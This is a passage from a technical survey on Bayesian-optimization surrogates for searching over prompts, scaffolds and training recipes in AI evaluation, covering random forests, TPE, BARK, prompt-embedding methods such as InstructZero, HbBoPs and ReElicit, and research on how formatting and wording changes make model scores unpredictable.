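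SMAC limits the damage from a misleading forest by choosing every second configuration at random. It saves compute on these extra trials by testing each new configuration on one part of the data at a time and dropping it once it does worse than the current best. An evaluator could do the same with batches of tasks. Another remedy is a forest designed to give better uncertainty estimates. *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (Krokidas, Rekatsinas et al., 2026) cites work on one such design, the Mondrian forest, which matched or beat SMAC's forest on four search problems.

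### Comparing good trials with bad ones

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) compares good trials with bad ones instead of predicting a score. It is a core method in the search package Optuna, and some prompt optimizers, such as MIPRO, use it. As Watanabe (2023) describes in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, TPE ranks the trials, divides them into good and bad groups, and estimates how often each option occurs in each group. It then draws candidates that resemble the good trials and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability in the good group to probability in the bad group.

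Suppose the evaluator counts the best 15 of 60 trials as good. One scaffold appears in 9 of those 15 (0.60) and in 12 of the other 45 (0.27), a ratio of 2.25. Of the 21 trials with this scaffold, 9 were good, or 43%, compared with 25% of all trials.

The ratio ranks configurations by their probability of beating the threshold between the groups. How far they would beat it doesn't affect the ranking, which is also true of the older acquisition function that maximises the probability of any improvement. Optuna's default threshold is stricter than the one in the example and counts only the best tenth of trials as good. With 60 trials, the good group contains 6, so one lucky score can change an option's share of that group by 17 percentage points.

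TPE therefore smooths the counts. Without smoothing, an option missing from the good group would have a probability of zero there. Each group gets the equivalent of one extra trial spread evenly over all the options, and each real trial gives a little weight to the options it didn't use. If all trials have equal weight, Optuna's formula for three scaffold options lowers the ratio in the example from 2.25 to about 2.0. In Watanabe's tests, versions in which trials gave no weight to other options almost never ranked among the best 5%.

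TPE needs no defaults for unused settings. Thornton and colleagues explain that it keeps separate densities for each setting and updates them only with trials that use that setting. For example, only trials with planning update the densities for planning depth, so trials of the bare model don't affect them.

### When the best options only work together

The original TPE multiplies separate densities for each parameter, so it misses interactions between parameters. Suppose a search runs 60 trials, 15 for each pairing of two prompts with two scaffolds. Of the best 12 trials, six pair prompt A with the tool-using scaffold and six pair prompt B with the planning scaffold. Prompt A appears in half of these 12 good trials and half of the 48 bad ones, so its ratio of good to bad density is 1, as are the ratios for prompt B and both scaffolds. TPE would therefore rate all four pairings equally. Densities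 fitted to whole configurations would give each successful pairing a ratio of 6/12 divided by 9/48, or 2.67, and the other two pairings a ratio of zero before smoothing.

Watanabe compared the separate and joint versions on 51 functions and tuning problems, with 200 trials per search, and recommended the joint version. The clearest exception was one artificial function with many peaks, where searching each setting separately worked well. On the artificial functions with five inputs, the choice of version mattered more after 200 trials than after 50, which suggests the joint version needs data to learn interactions.

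None of those problems had conditional settings, and the joint version can't use trials with missing settings directly. Optuna's "group" option avoids this by fitting separate densities for each combination of settings that exist together, using only trials with exactly those settings. Like fitting a separate Gaussian process to each branch, this can capture interactions within a group but loses information from the others, and some groups may have hardly any trials.

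SMAC's trees can also have trouble with the four pairings of prompt and scaffold. If the two successful pairings have the same average score, and so do the two unsuccessful ones, splitting on prompt or scaffold alone leaves two halves with the same mean. Neither looks useful as a first split, although the two together would separate the successes from the failures. A tree may still make one of these splits by chance and then find the other, but it may first split on chance patterns in the recipes until too few trials are left to split again.

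### Using trees as a kernel

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees instead of averaging large ones. *BARK* (Boyne, Folch and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 trees, each accounting for part of the score that the others leave unexplained. A prior favours small trees. At the usual settings, a tree's first node splits with probability 0.95, a node one level down with probability 0.24, and a node below that with probability 0.11, so before any trials more than half of the trees have exactly one split. A program explores possible sets of trees by adding, removing or changing splits, and favours sets that explain the scores well and are likely under the prior.

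Each sample from BART gives one fixed prediction per configuration, so estimating the uncertainty takes many samples. BARK, short for BART Kernel, turns the trees into a kernel for a Gaussian process. The correlation between two configurations is the share of trees in which they fall into the same leaf, so two configurations that share a leaf in 40 of 50 trees have a correlation of 0.8.

This kernel can describe the broken recipe. Suppose 35 of 50 trees separate configurations that combine recipe 7 with a scaffold from everything else, and no tree separates the other recipes. Two configurations that use a scaffold and differ only in recipe then have a correlation of 0.3 if the recipes are 7 and 8, and 1 if they are 8 and 9. An overlap kernel would give both pairs the same correlation.

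Several earlier methods fitted a forest, then used it as a fixed kernel. BARK instead samples 16 forests and averages the acquisition function over the resulting Gaussian processes, so the search also accounts for uncertainty about where the splits belong. Boyne and colleagues let BARK split anywhere in a setting's range, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the trials. BART usually splits at values already tested, which leaves its uncertainty flat between trials and beyond them.

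### How BARK performed on mixed spaces

Boyne and colleagues ran each search 20 times. On the artificial problems and all the applied ones except the compounds, each search began with up to 30 random trials and continued for 100 more. They compared BARK with BART, SMAC, a Gaussian process with standard kernels, and two other tree-based methods, LeafGP and Entmoot. LeafGP uses a fixed forest as its kernel.

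| Problem | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function drawn from BART's prior | 10 continuous, 10 with five options | BARK did best |
| Partly discrete Rosenbrock function | 4 continuous, 6 with four values | Entmoot beat BARK |
| Tuning a support vector machine | 3 continuous, 50 yes-or-no | BARK beat the Gaussian process |
| Choosing pesticides | 25 with five options | BARK beat the Gaussian process |
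| Tuning boosted trees | 4 continuous, 1 integer, 3 with two options | Gaussian process found the best final value |
| Choosing among 403 compounds | 3 categorical, many numerical | BARK and BART found the best compound in fewer trials than the Gaussian process |

BARK consistently beat LeafGP, which suggests that accounting for uncertainty about the trees helps. Its advantage over the Gaussian process is harder to interpret. The pesticide problem has about 3 × 10¹⁷ configurations, so the Gaussian process had to search over one-hot codes as if they were continuous and often got stuck. When tuning boosted trees, the Gaussian process could go through every combination of categories, using the mixture of sum and product kernels from Ru and colleagues, and it won. An evaluator with 2,508 configurations can also go through all of them. The trees won on the compounds, which were also a finite list,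 but 16 of the numerical columns were random noise, which a tree can leave out by never splitting on them.

Boyne and colleagues also tested prediction on its own. With 300 training examples and eight continuous inputs, BARK predicted the strength of concrete with a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.17 for BART. On student grades, with 250 examples and 30 inputs, 17 of them categorical, the error was 0.73 for BARK and 0.72 for BART. If these errors are on BARK's standardised scale, where scores have a variance of 1, both models explained only about a quarter of the variation in grades. Grades may simply be hard to predict, but an evaluator with 60 trials has far less data than either test used.

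Other comparisons give mixed results. Krokidas and colleagues tested four surrogates on eight functions with four inputs each, running 1,000 trials per search. NGBoost, which usually builds its predictions from decision trees, made the best use of its trials on six of the eight, while the Gaussian process came last or second to last on most. In Watanabe's comparison, however, HEBO, a search method based on Gaussian processes, beat the improved TPE at 200 trials except on problems with 30 inputs, even though it used one-hot codes for categories. HEBO took 2.5 hours to choose 200 configurations on the 30-input problems, but that wait is acceptable for an evaluator whose trials cost thousands of dollars.

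The quality of the Gaussian process may explain some of the difference, since Krokidas and colleagues used a standard one and HEBO had won an optimization competition. The choice of test functions also matters. Two of Boyne and colleagues' artificial functions came from BART, and Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato drew theirs from a Gaussian process. On a real task, tuning a neural network with 150 trials, their Gaussian process beat SMAC but finished only slightly ahead of TPE.

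### Trees assume smoothness too

Trees allow abrupt jumps, but they still assume some smoothness. Every tree assumes that configurations in the same leaf have the same expected score, and small trees assume that a few splits explain most of the variation. BART's prior also favours additive effects over interactions between settings, because it favours small trees, and a tree with one split can only describe the effect of a single setting.

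In BARK, the near configurations, whose scores should be correlated, are those that often share a leaf. Boyne and colleagues discuss a simplified case in which the splits are random and their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. With very many trees, the correlation between two configurations with numerical settings approaches

correlation = exp(−λ × average distance per setting)

where each setting runs from 0 to 1. This is a standard Gaussian process kernel. BARK's own prior prefers smaller trees, and Boyne and colleagues show that its correlations differ considerably from this formula. They still fall as configurations move apart, because a split is more likely to come between them.

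If the configurations' scores were unrelated to one another, 60 trials would not help predict which of the other 2,448 score higher, and the best prediction for each would be the overall mean. A forest would still find chance patterns in the 60 scores and rank the rest by them. The evaluator could detect this by predicting the scores of trials left out of the fit and checking whether the forest does better than the mean.

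Trees also do badly when scores change gradually. Boyne and colleagues attribute BARK's failure on the Rosenbrock function to this weakness, because the function's best point lies in a very shallow region that constant steps describe poorly. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* reduces the problem by choosing split points at random between tested values, so that the average over many trees is close to a straight line between them. Planning depth is the only numeric setting in the evaluator's space, and it has three values, so this weakness should matter little there.

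### Scores above the best one seen

Each leaf in SMAC's forest predicts the mean of observed scores, so the forest can't predict a score higher than the best one observed. Suppose the starting configuration scores 0.30, changing only the prompt raises this to 0.45, and changing only the recipe raises it to 0.50. If these are the only trials, the forest can't predict more than 0.50 for the new prompt and recipe together. BART can add the two gains and predict up to 0.65.

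The forest can guide a search without predicting a record score, because it only has to rank the candidates. If it puts the untested combination near the top, the evaluator will measure the real score. The limit matters more when the evaluator stops testing and uses the forest to estimate how high the remaining scores could go.

### Prompts the trees have never seen

A random forest that represents prompts only by their labels has no information about a new prompt. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, a categorical split sends an option to one branch if it belongs to a listed set and to the other branch if it doesn't. A prompt added halfway through the search belongs to none of the sets, so it always goes to the second branch. Its predicted score then depends on which prompts the program happened to list.

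TPE has the same difficulty, because it treats every pair of different options as equally similar. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Can Solve Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization More Efficiently* (Abe, Wang and Watanabe, 2025) tested it on four artificial problems whose main choice had between 500 and 5,040 options. After 100 trials, standard TPE was indistinguishable from random search on three of the four. With a distance defined between options, so that a good trial also raised the probability of similar ones, TPE found better solutions on all four.

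On two of the problems, each option was a list of numbers, and its score was its distance from the best option, measured with the same distance function that TPE used. The function therefore tracked the scores by design. For prompts, the evaluator would first have to find a distance function that tracks their scores.

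## The case for turning prompts into numerical features

Researchers who favour numerical features argue that prompts look like unordered categories only because labels such as "prompt 1" and "prompt 2" leave out everything about the text. They try to find features that place similar prompts close together, so that scores change gradually from one prompt to the next. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that, on any one task, a few properties, such as how firmly the prompt controls the answer format, may account for most of the differences in score.

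The usual starting point is an embedding from a language model, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression*, Tang, Yang and Song (2024) found that embeddings can beat hand-made features in regressions with many inputs. They explain this partly by the fact that embeddings of numerical data preserve Lipschitz continuity, so the result can change only by a limited amount over a given distance. This explanation covers numbers written as text, but prompt wording may behave differently.

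### InstructZero: searching through soft prompts

A soft prompt is a list of numbers that a language model takes as input in place of words. Because the numbers vary continuously, a search can move through them in small steps. *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses soft prompts to find instructions for ChatGPT, which accepts only text.

1. The search program proposes a soft prompt of 10 numbers.
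2. A random matrix expands it to the thousands of numbers that Vicuna, an open model, can take as input. The expansion roughly preserves distances, so neighbouring soft prompts stay neighbours.
3. Vicuna reads the soft prompt and five solved examples of the task, and writes an instruction in English.
4. ChatGPT follows the instruction on 20 other examples, and its accuracy is the score.
5. A Gaussian process learns from the scores, and expected improvement picks the next 25 soft prompts.

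*Use Your INSTINCT* (2023) describes this as converting a combinatorial problem into a continuous one. But only the soft prompt is continuous. Vicuna writes separate words, so two neighbouring soft prompts may produce the same instruction or two very different ones. Chen and colleagues therefore combine an ordinary kernel on soft prompts, the latent kernel, with a measure of how similar the instructions are. Two instructions are similar if ChatGPT tends to give the same answers under both. For soft prompts p and q, the combined kernel is

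k(p, q) = l(p)ᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ l(q)

L is the table of latent kernel values between the tested soft prompts, and S is the table of similarities between their instructions. The list l(p) holds the latent kernel values between p and each tested soft prompt. If p and q have both been tested, the formula gives exactly their entry in S.

Suppose tested soft prompts A and B have a latent correlation of 0.5, but their instructions lead to the same answers on 90% of inputs. An untested soft prompt C has a latent correlation of 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B. The combined kernel keeps C's value with A at 0.8 but raises its value with B from 0.4 to 0.72, because B's instruction usually leads to the same answers as A's. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) presents the kernel as a weighted average of the two similarities, but that is a different formula, and the search couldn't apply it to C because C's instruction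 has no answers to compare yet.

Chen and colleagues compared the combined kernel with one that uses only the soft prompts. The combined kernel led to better instructions on nine of ten tasks. On negating sentences, for example, accuracy was 0.80 with the combined kernel and 0.39 without it. The combined kernel did worse on unscrambling words, with 0.58 against 0.67. Distance between soft prompts alone apparently predicted performance poorly on several tasks.

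The formula gives a soft prompt far from every tested one a prior variance close to zero, because all the numbers in l(p) are close to zero. A standard kernel would leave such a prompt fully uncertain and so worth exploring.

### HbBoPs: learning features from the scores

Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, choose from a fixed list of 250 prompts, each combining one of 5 instructions with one of 50 sets of solved examples. Their method, HbBoPs, embeds the instruction and the examples separately, as 768 numbers each. Two small neural networks, one for each embedding, shorten them to 32 numbers each. A third network merges the results into 10 numbers, which a Gaussian process with a standard kernel takes as input.

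This arrangement is a deep kernel. Training adjusts the networks and the lengthscales together to make the observed scores as probable as possible. It can place prompts that perform alike close together, even if their original embeddings are far apart, and let scores change quickly in one region and slowly in another. Schneider and colleagues keep instructions and sets of examples separate because instructions tend to follow consistent patterns, while sets of examples differ more in content and order.

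HbBoPs reduces testing with Hyperband, a schedule that tries many prompts on a few questions, then tests the better ones on more. It fits its Gaussian process to the scores from the largest number of questions on which at least four prompts have been tested.

To show why learned features matter, Schneider and colleagues took the scores of all 250 prompts on a set of school mathematics problems. They trained the deep kernel on 200 of the prompts and plotted the other 50. They could see no relation between a prompt's position and its score in the original embeddings, or after principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, had reduced the embeddings to 10 numbers. In the learned features, good prompts were close together, and scores fell gradually with distance from them.

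This result is less direct support than it seems for the idea that a bad representation hides the smoothness. Each set of examples occurs in five of the 250 prompts, so almost every held-out prompt shared its examples with prompts used in training, and every one shared its instruction. The networks could have learned which instructions and examples work well without learning anything general about their text. An evaluator could test this by holding out every prompt that contains a particular instruction. The networks also trained on 200 prompts, eight times the 25 full evaluations that Schneider and colleagues allowed their searches, and the merging network alone has about 2,400 weights.

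### Embed-then-Regress: writing the whole configuration as a string

*Predicting from Strings* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns any configuration into text. An evaluator could write one as {"prompt": "Plan first", "scaffold": "planning", "tools": 5, "depth": 3, "recipe": 7}. For the bare model, the evaluator could omit the unused tools and depth settings instead of giving them default values.

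Embed-then-Regress passes the string through T5, a language model whose weights stay fixed, and averages the output over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce an embedding. A second network takes the embeddings and scores of past trials, along with the embedding of an untested candidate, and returns a predicted score and a standard deviation for that candidate. Nguyen and colleagues train this network beforehand on a million artificial tasks, so its weights don't need to be fitted during a search. An evolutionary algorithm proposes candidates by altering earlier ones, and the program tests the one whose predicted score plus 1.8 standard deviations is highest.

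On 20 tuning problems, the method was typically about as efficient as a strong Gaussian process, although it had been trained only on artificial functions. The problems were simulated with decision trees fitted to real tuning results. Larger T5 models predicted better on artificial functions whose strings contained no English words, but Tang and colleagues found that larger models don't always improve regression.

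Nguyen and colleagues mention prompts only as a future application. They cut strings off after 400 tokens, so a long prompt at the start could push the scaffold and recipe out of the string. Even below that limit, the scaffold's name would be only a few of the hundreds of tokens being averaged, although it might affect the score more than the rest of the text.

### ReElicit: asking a language model for the features

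Lin and colleagues at Meta replace the general-purpose embedding with a few properties that a language model names for the task. Their method, ReElicit, works in rounds.

1. The evaluator tests five prompts that the language model wrote from a description of the task.
2. The language model reads the description, the prompts and their scores, and proposes a set of features. It defines each feature and describes what values of 0 and 1 mean. The program repeats this step to get five sets.
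3. The language model rates every prompt on every feature, this time without seeing the scores.
4. For each set, the program measures how well a Gaussian process predicts the scores of prompts left out of the fit. It keeps the set with the lowest error. From the second round on, the previous set competes as well.
5. The Gaussian process selects five targets, for example 0.85 for conciseness and 0.70 for step-by-step guidance.
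6. For each target, the language model writes five drafts and rates them. It then revises the closest draft up to five times, starting with the feature that is furthest off.
7. The evaluator tests the five new prompts, and the program returns to step 2.

After six batches, the evaluator has tested 30 prompts. Lin and colleagues ran the method on ten tasks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B named the features and wrote the prompts for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

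One task was to identify the sarcastic one of two statements. After five prompts, one of the chosen features was how strongly the prompt emphasised the speaker's intent and the audience's interpretation. By the fifth round, with 25 scores available, a chosen feature was higher for prompts that avoided such considerations. The language model had described both features as causes of better performance, so its explanations are hypotheses, and the scores are needed to choose between them.

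### What ReElicit's theorem assumes

Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how much a search can lose by using imperfect features. They suppose that there is an ideal embedding in which the score is a smooth function of a prompt's position. The true score of the chosen prompt is then below that of the best prompt by at most

δ + 2BLη

- δ is how far the chosen prompt falls short of the best one according to the closest approximation of the true scores that the named features allow.
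- B limits how complicated the score function is in the ideal embedding. Scores that change sharply between neighbouring prompts need a large B.
- L limits how quickly the kernel's internal description of a prompt changes as its position changes.
- η is the representation error, the largest distance between any prompt's position under the named features and its position in the ideal embedding.

The approximation can be wrong by at most BLη for any prompt. This error counts twice in the loss because the approximation may be too low for the best prompt and too high for the chosen one. If δ is 0.02, BL is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.12. If BL is 10 instead, the bound is 2.02, which is uninformative when scores run from 0 to 1.

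The theorem assumes smoothness in the ideal embedding but doesn't prove it. For a finite list of prompts, even erratic scores meet the assumption under common kernels if B is large enough. The assumption is therefore useful only if B is small, and Lin and colleagues don't estimate B. They suggest that small changes in a prompt's meaning can produce gradual changes in average performance, but that is the point in dispute. They also expect η to shrink as the language model receives more scores and identifies better features. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and because η is a maximum over all prompts, one badly placed prompt can keep it large. The theorem also doesn't establish how many trials are needed to make δ small.

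### How well ReElicit's features predict scores

The diagnostics are more informative than the theorem. During the searches, the Gaussian process learned from only 5 to 25 scored prompts and usually used two or three features. Lin and colleagues tested it on prompts left out of the fit, and its mean squared error was significantly lower than that of a rule that always predicts the mean. Naming new features each round reduced the error further than keeping the first set, though it didn't significantly improve the final prompts.

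These errors probably make the re-elicited features look better than they are. The language model receives all the scores when it names the features, including those that the program later leaves out of the fit. The program also picks the feature set with the lowest error from up to six, then reports that error as the measure of fit. With five prompts, a set may have a low error by chance.

The result for the first feature set is more convincing because the language model chose those features after seeing only five of the 25 scores. They still predicted scores better than the mean did. A stricter test would fix the features and the Gaussian process after each round and measure the error only on the next five prompts.

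On the sarcasm task, the mean squared error fell from 0.061 with five prompts to 0.012 with 25. If the errors are in units of accuracy, the typical error fell from about 0.25 to 0.11. Having more data would explain some of that fall, whatever the features. An error of 0.11 could still be too large for choosing between two good prompts.

The ratings were stable. When the language model rated the same prompts three times on the same features, using a scale from 0 to 1, fewer than 4% of the ratings had a standard deviation above 0.05, and only 0.7% had one above 0.1. The arrangement of the prompts changed only moderately between rounds, with an average similarity of 0.81 on a measure where 1 means the same arrangement up to rotation and scale. A surrogate needs consistent ratings, but a language model could rate an irrelevant property just as consistently.

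### Too many dimensions for a few dozen trials

The first objection to embeddings is their size. A standard Gaussian process with one lengthscale per dimension would have to learn 768 lengthscales from 60 scores. Lin and colleagues argue that a surrogate fitted to a few observations in thousands of dimensions gives uninformative predictions. Principal component analysis can shorten the embedding, but it keeps the directions in which prompts differ most, which may have little to do with performance.

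The reply to this objection is to choose the features using the scores or earlier data. HbBoPs trains networks on the scores, ReElicit has a language model propose features that separate good prompts from bad ones, and Embed-then-Regress is first trained on other tasks. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) reports better results on 19 chemistry problems when a language model's embeddings were trained together with the Gaussian process than when they were fixed. But choosing features from the scores also uses up data. Two features are easy to fit, but a language model that can name thousands of properties has many chances to find two that match 25 scores by accident. The size of the embedding may also matter less than the objection suggests. In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, a Gaussian process with priors adjusted for many dimensions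 found better prompts from the raw embeddings than a standard one did.

Features would add little to the example with 2,508 configurations, which has only four prompts. A search that spread its 60 trials evenly would test each prompt 15 times and could estimate its average effect directly. Features would be useful if the evaluator had hundreds of prompts, or added a fifth one halfway through and needed to predict its effect. Features could also work for the 18 recipes, if the evaluator described the training data and method of each.

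### Changes that leave the meaning intact

General-purpose embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so two prompts that differ only in a line break or a separator can have nearly the same embedding. Their scores can still differ, for example if one prompt leads the model to write tool calls that the scaffold can't parse. Chen and colleagues themselves note that paraphrasing an instruction can make a model fail some tasks.

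Suppose a prompt scores 0.60 and the kernel assigns a reformatted copy a correlation of 0.99 with it. With the prior mean and variances from the earlier example, the Gaussian process predicts 0.54 for the copy, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the copy's true score is 0.10, the prediction is off by almost five standard deviations. A kernel that treats all prompts as equally different would have given a larger standard deviation, so the error would have been smaller relative to it.

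Supporters can answer that formatting should be one of the features. Lin and colleagues list answer-format control as a property that ReElicit might use, and Schneider and colleagues suggest adding a categorical variable for styles such as JSON and Markdown. Neither suggestion helps with a change that nobody thought to describe, and Schneider and colleagues left formatting out of their experiments. InstructZero's kernel could detect such a change from the model's answers, but only after someone tests the reformatted prompt. How much this matters depends on how often small changes have large effects.

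### From features back to text

A search over features may select a point that corresponds to no existing prompt, so the search also needs a way to turn points into text. Sabbatella, Ponti and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach for prompt optimization in pretrained language models*, treated the choice of words as continuous and rounded the result to the nearest words. This produced strings such as "steady especially Hollywood father contracts". On the task with the largest vocabulary, about 117,000 entries, accuracy was 29.6%, the lowest of the methods they list. But on another task, these nonsense prompts tied for best among methods without access to the model's internals. The model was RoBERTa, much older and smaller than current ones, but the result shows that a prompt can score well for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

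InstructZero and ReElicit avoid nonsense by having a language model write the prompt, but the text may not match the requested point. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion loses information, so ReElicit rates and revises its drafts. They found that prompts closer to their targets were more likely to beat the best score so far. This is some evidence that the targets are useful, although targets close to prompts that already work may also be easier to reach.

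Some requested coordinates may be impossible to reach. In *Output-Space Search* (2026), a model wrote programs to match requested coordinates, but its programs covered only an uneven part of the requested space. When an output misses its target, a surrogate that records the score at the requested coordinates is fitted to the wrong point. ReElicit prevents this by rating the finished prompts again before each new fit, so the Gaussian process uses their actual features. A method that chooses from a fixed list, such as HbBoPs, never has to convert features into text, but it can't find a prompt better than the best one on the list.

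## The case that small prompt changes make performance unpredictable

Gaussian processes, trees and prompt features all rely on related configurations having similar scores. The opposing view is that prompts rarely meet this condition. In its strongest form, the argument is that an edit too small to change a prompt's meaning can move its score by tens of points in a direction nobody can predict, and that the same edit can have the opposite effect on another model. If so, past trials are almost useless for predicting how untested prompts will score, and a surrogate would choose no better than chance.

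### Example order and formatting

The early evidence came from few-shot prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the question. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples from a sentiment task. Models classified more than 85% of the test sentences correctly with some orders but only about 50% with others, which is no better than guessing. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 orders was 0.05, so how well an order worked with one size did not help predict how well it would work with the other. *Order Matters* (2025) also finds that the order of the examples sometimes matters as much as the choice of examples.

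Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering in prompts. Their tool, FormatSpread, builds formats from a fixed grammar, so all versions of a prompt have the same meaning. They used 53 tasks with Llama 2 models, Falcon models and GPT-3.5, all far behind today's frontier. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

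On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%, although the version with colons did better under another scoring rule. A format that beat another on one model also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### A test along chains of edits

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly as a prompt's format changes. They made one small edit to a format, made a second edit to the result, and measured the accuracy of all three versions. They argue that if accuracy changes smoothly, it should often rise twice or fall twice. They ran 300 of these chains on each of 24 tasks. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. Three unrelated scores would do so 33.3% of the time, because two of the six possible orders of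 three numbers are rising or falling. Sclar and colleagues conclude that methods that improve a prompt in small steps may not work well.

The result is strong evidence against a simple model in which every edit has its own fixed effect and the two edits in a chain change different settings. Under that model, the second edit would be as likely to change performance in the same direction as the first as in the opposite direction, so about half of the chains would be steady.

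It is weaker evidence against other patterns. Suppose the presence of a colon determines the score, and one edit in six adds or removes it. In most chains neither edit touches the colon, so the differences in score are noise. Only about 37% of chains would be steady, even though a surrogate could learn the colon's effect from a few trials. If a fifth of the tasks were like this and the rest had no pattern, the overall share of steady chains would rise by less than one percentage point.

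Other results from the same work suggest that such tasks exist. Sclar and colleagues scored 500 formats on each of 31 tasks with the smallest Llama 2 model. On 43% of the tasks, at least two separators between a field's name and its text gave clearly different accuracy, meaning that the middle halves of their scores did not overlap. List numbering styles made a clear difference on 45% of tasks. Capitalization did so on only 3%, and the brackets around item numbers made no clear difference on any. A surrogate that records separators and numbering could therefore predict some of the differences in accuracy on many tasks, but accuracy would still vary a lot among formats that share the same choice.

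### A search that treats every format separately

FormatSpread searches with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality. Each format has its own probability distribution for its accuracy, which starts centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, and updates only that format's distribution. It searches for the best format this way, then for the worst.

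Sclar and colleagues call this method Bayesian optimization, but a result for one format never changes the prediction for another. In Gaussian process terms, the correlation between any two formats is zero. The method reduces the number of evaluations by testing poor formats on fewer questions. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers in total, it estimated the gap between the best and worst format to within 1 point, compared with 4 points when every format got the same number of questions.

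That saving depends on testing every format at least briefly. An evaluator who can run the equivalent of 60 full trials and has 2,508 configurations could give each one only 2.4% of a full trial. If a full trial consists of 100 tasks, that is two or three tasks per configuration, too few to tell good configurations from bad ones. The evaluator would need to use results from some configurations to predict how others perform, but under the erratic view there is no way to do this.

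### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on GPT-4o and four open models: Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character ranged from 16 points for the larger Llama to 46 for GPT-4o. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the open models had gaps of only 2 to 10 points. None of the five was a frontier model by then, and OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

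GPT-4o's 46-point range comes mostly from one character. It averaged 69% across the 30 characters and scored 79% at best, but it scored 33% with a question mark. That result accounts for more than half of the variance. The question mark was also the worst choice for Gemma 2 on both tests, and either a line break or an exclamation mark was the best choice on MMLU for each of the four open models. Telling the model which character separates the examples helped, raising the larger Llama's average on a test of common sense from 52% to 78%.

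Rewording has a more regular effect. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword the questions in three benchmarks, either by substituting synonyms or by changing the sentence structure. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but not OpenAI's or Google's flagship models. On MMLU, synonyms lowered average accuracy by 7.7 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 1.6.

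Some of the loss from synonyms probably occurred because the rewriting damaged some questions. In one example, it turned the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory in psychology, into "Ladder of necessities". The loss was also consistent across models. All 18 models that originally scored above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A surrogate given data on which questions contained synonyms could learn this loss from a few trials. On the other two benchmarks, the average losses were smaller but the rankings changed more.

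*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes medical models as fragile but reports mild average effects. The study used 100 medical exam questions with GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models, none of them near the frontier. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with restructured sentences. Individual answers could still change completely, as when restructuring a prompt changed a model's diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. A few such changes would matter to a doctor relying on a single answer, even though they would barely affect a benchmark score.

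Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), looks at single questions more systematically. It covers four Llama and Qwen models that Sadrieh fine-tuned, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how frontier models behave. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst prompt templates on each question and averaged those gaps, and also measured the gap over the whole dataset. The two results would be equal if the same templates were best and worst on every question. On average, the whole-dataset gap was 54% smaller, which means that the best template often differs from question to question. The difference was smaller for the larger models, at 53% for the 8-billion Llama and 41% for the 8-billion Qwen.

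This kind of variation can make a benchmark score easier to predict. Suppose a model solves questions 1 to 6 out of ten with template A, and questions 5 to 10 with template B. The results differ on eight questions, but both templates score 60%, so a surrogate that predicts the total has no difference to model. The disagreement would matter if the evaluator used only a few questions, moved to a new set of tasks, or wanted to know how many questions the model can solve with at least one template, which here is all ten.

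### Why prompts with the same meaning can give different answers

One explanation is that a prompt can push the model towards a particular answer whatever the question. The 2021 paper *Calibrate Before Use* traces the instability of few-shot prompts to a bias towards answers that appear near the end of the prompt or are common in the model's training data. A small edit can shift this bias and change many answers at once, causing a large drop in accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that most of their failing prompts made the model choose one label far too often. Correcting the bias raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied a lot with the order of the examples.

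Formatting can also affect which parts of the prompt the model uses. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention score for the correct key was 25% higher with a line break than with a space.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and Chu treat the log-probability of the correct answer as a function of the hidden state and approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line near one point. For two prompts with the same meaning, this gives approximately

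change in log-probability ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the hidden states

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. If its size is 0.02 and the hidden state moves a distance of 70, the log-probability can change by up to 1.4, enough to reduce the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.20.

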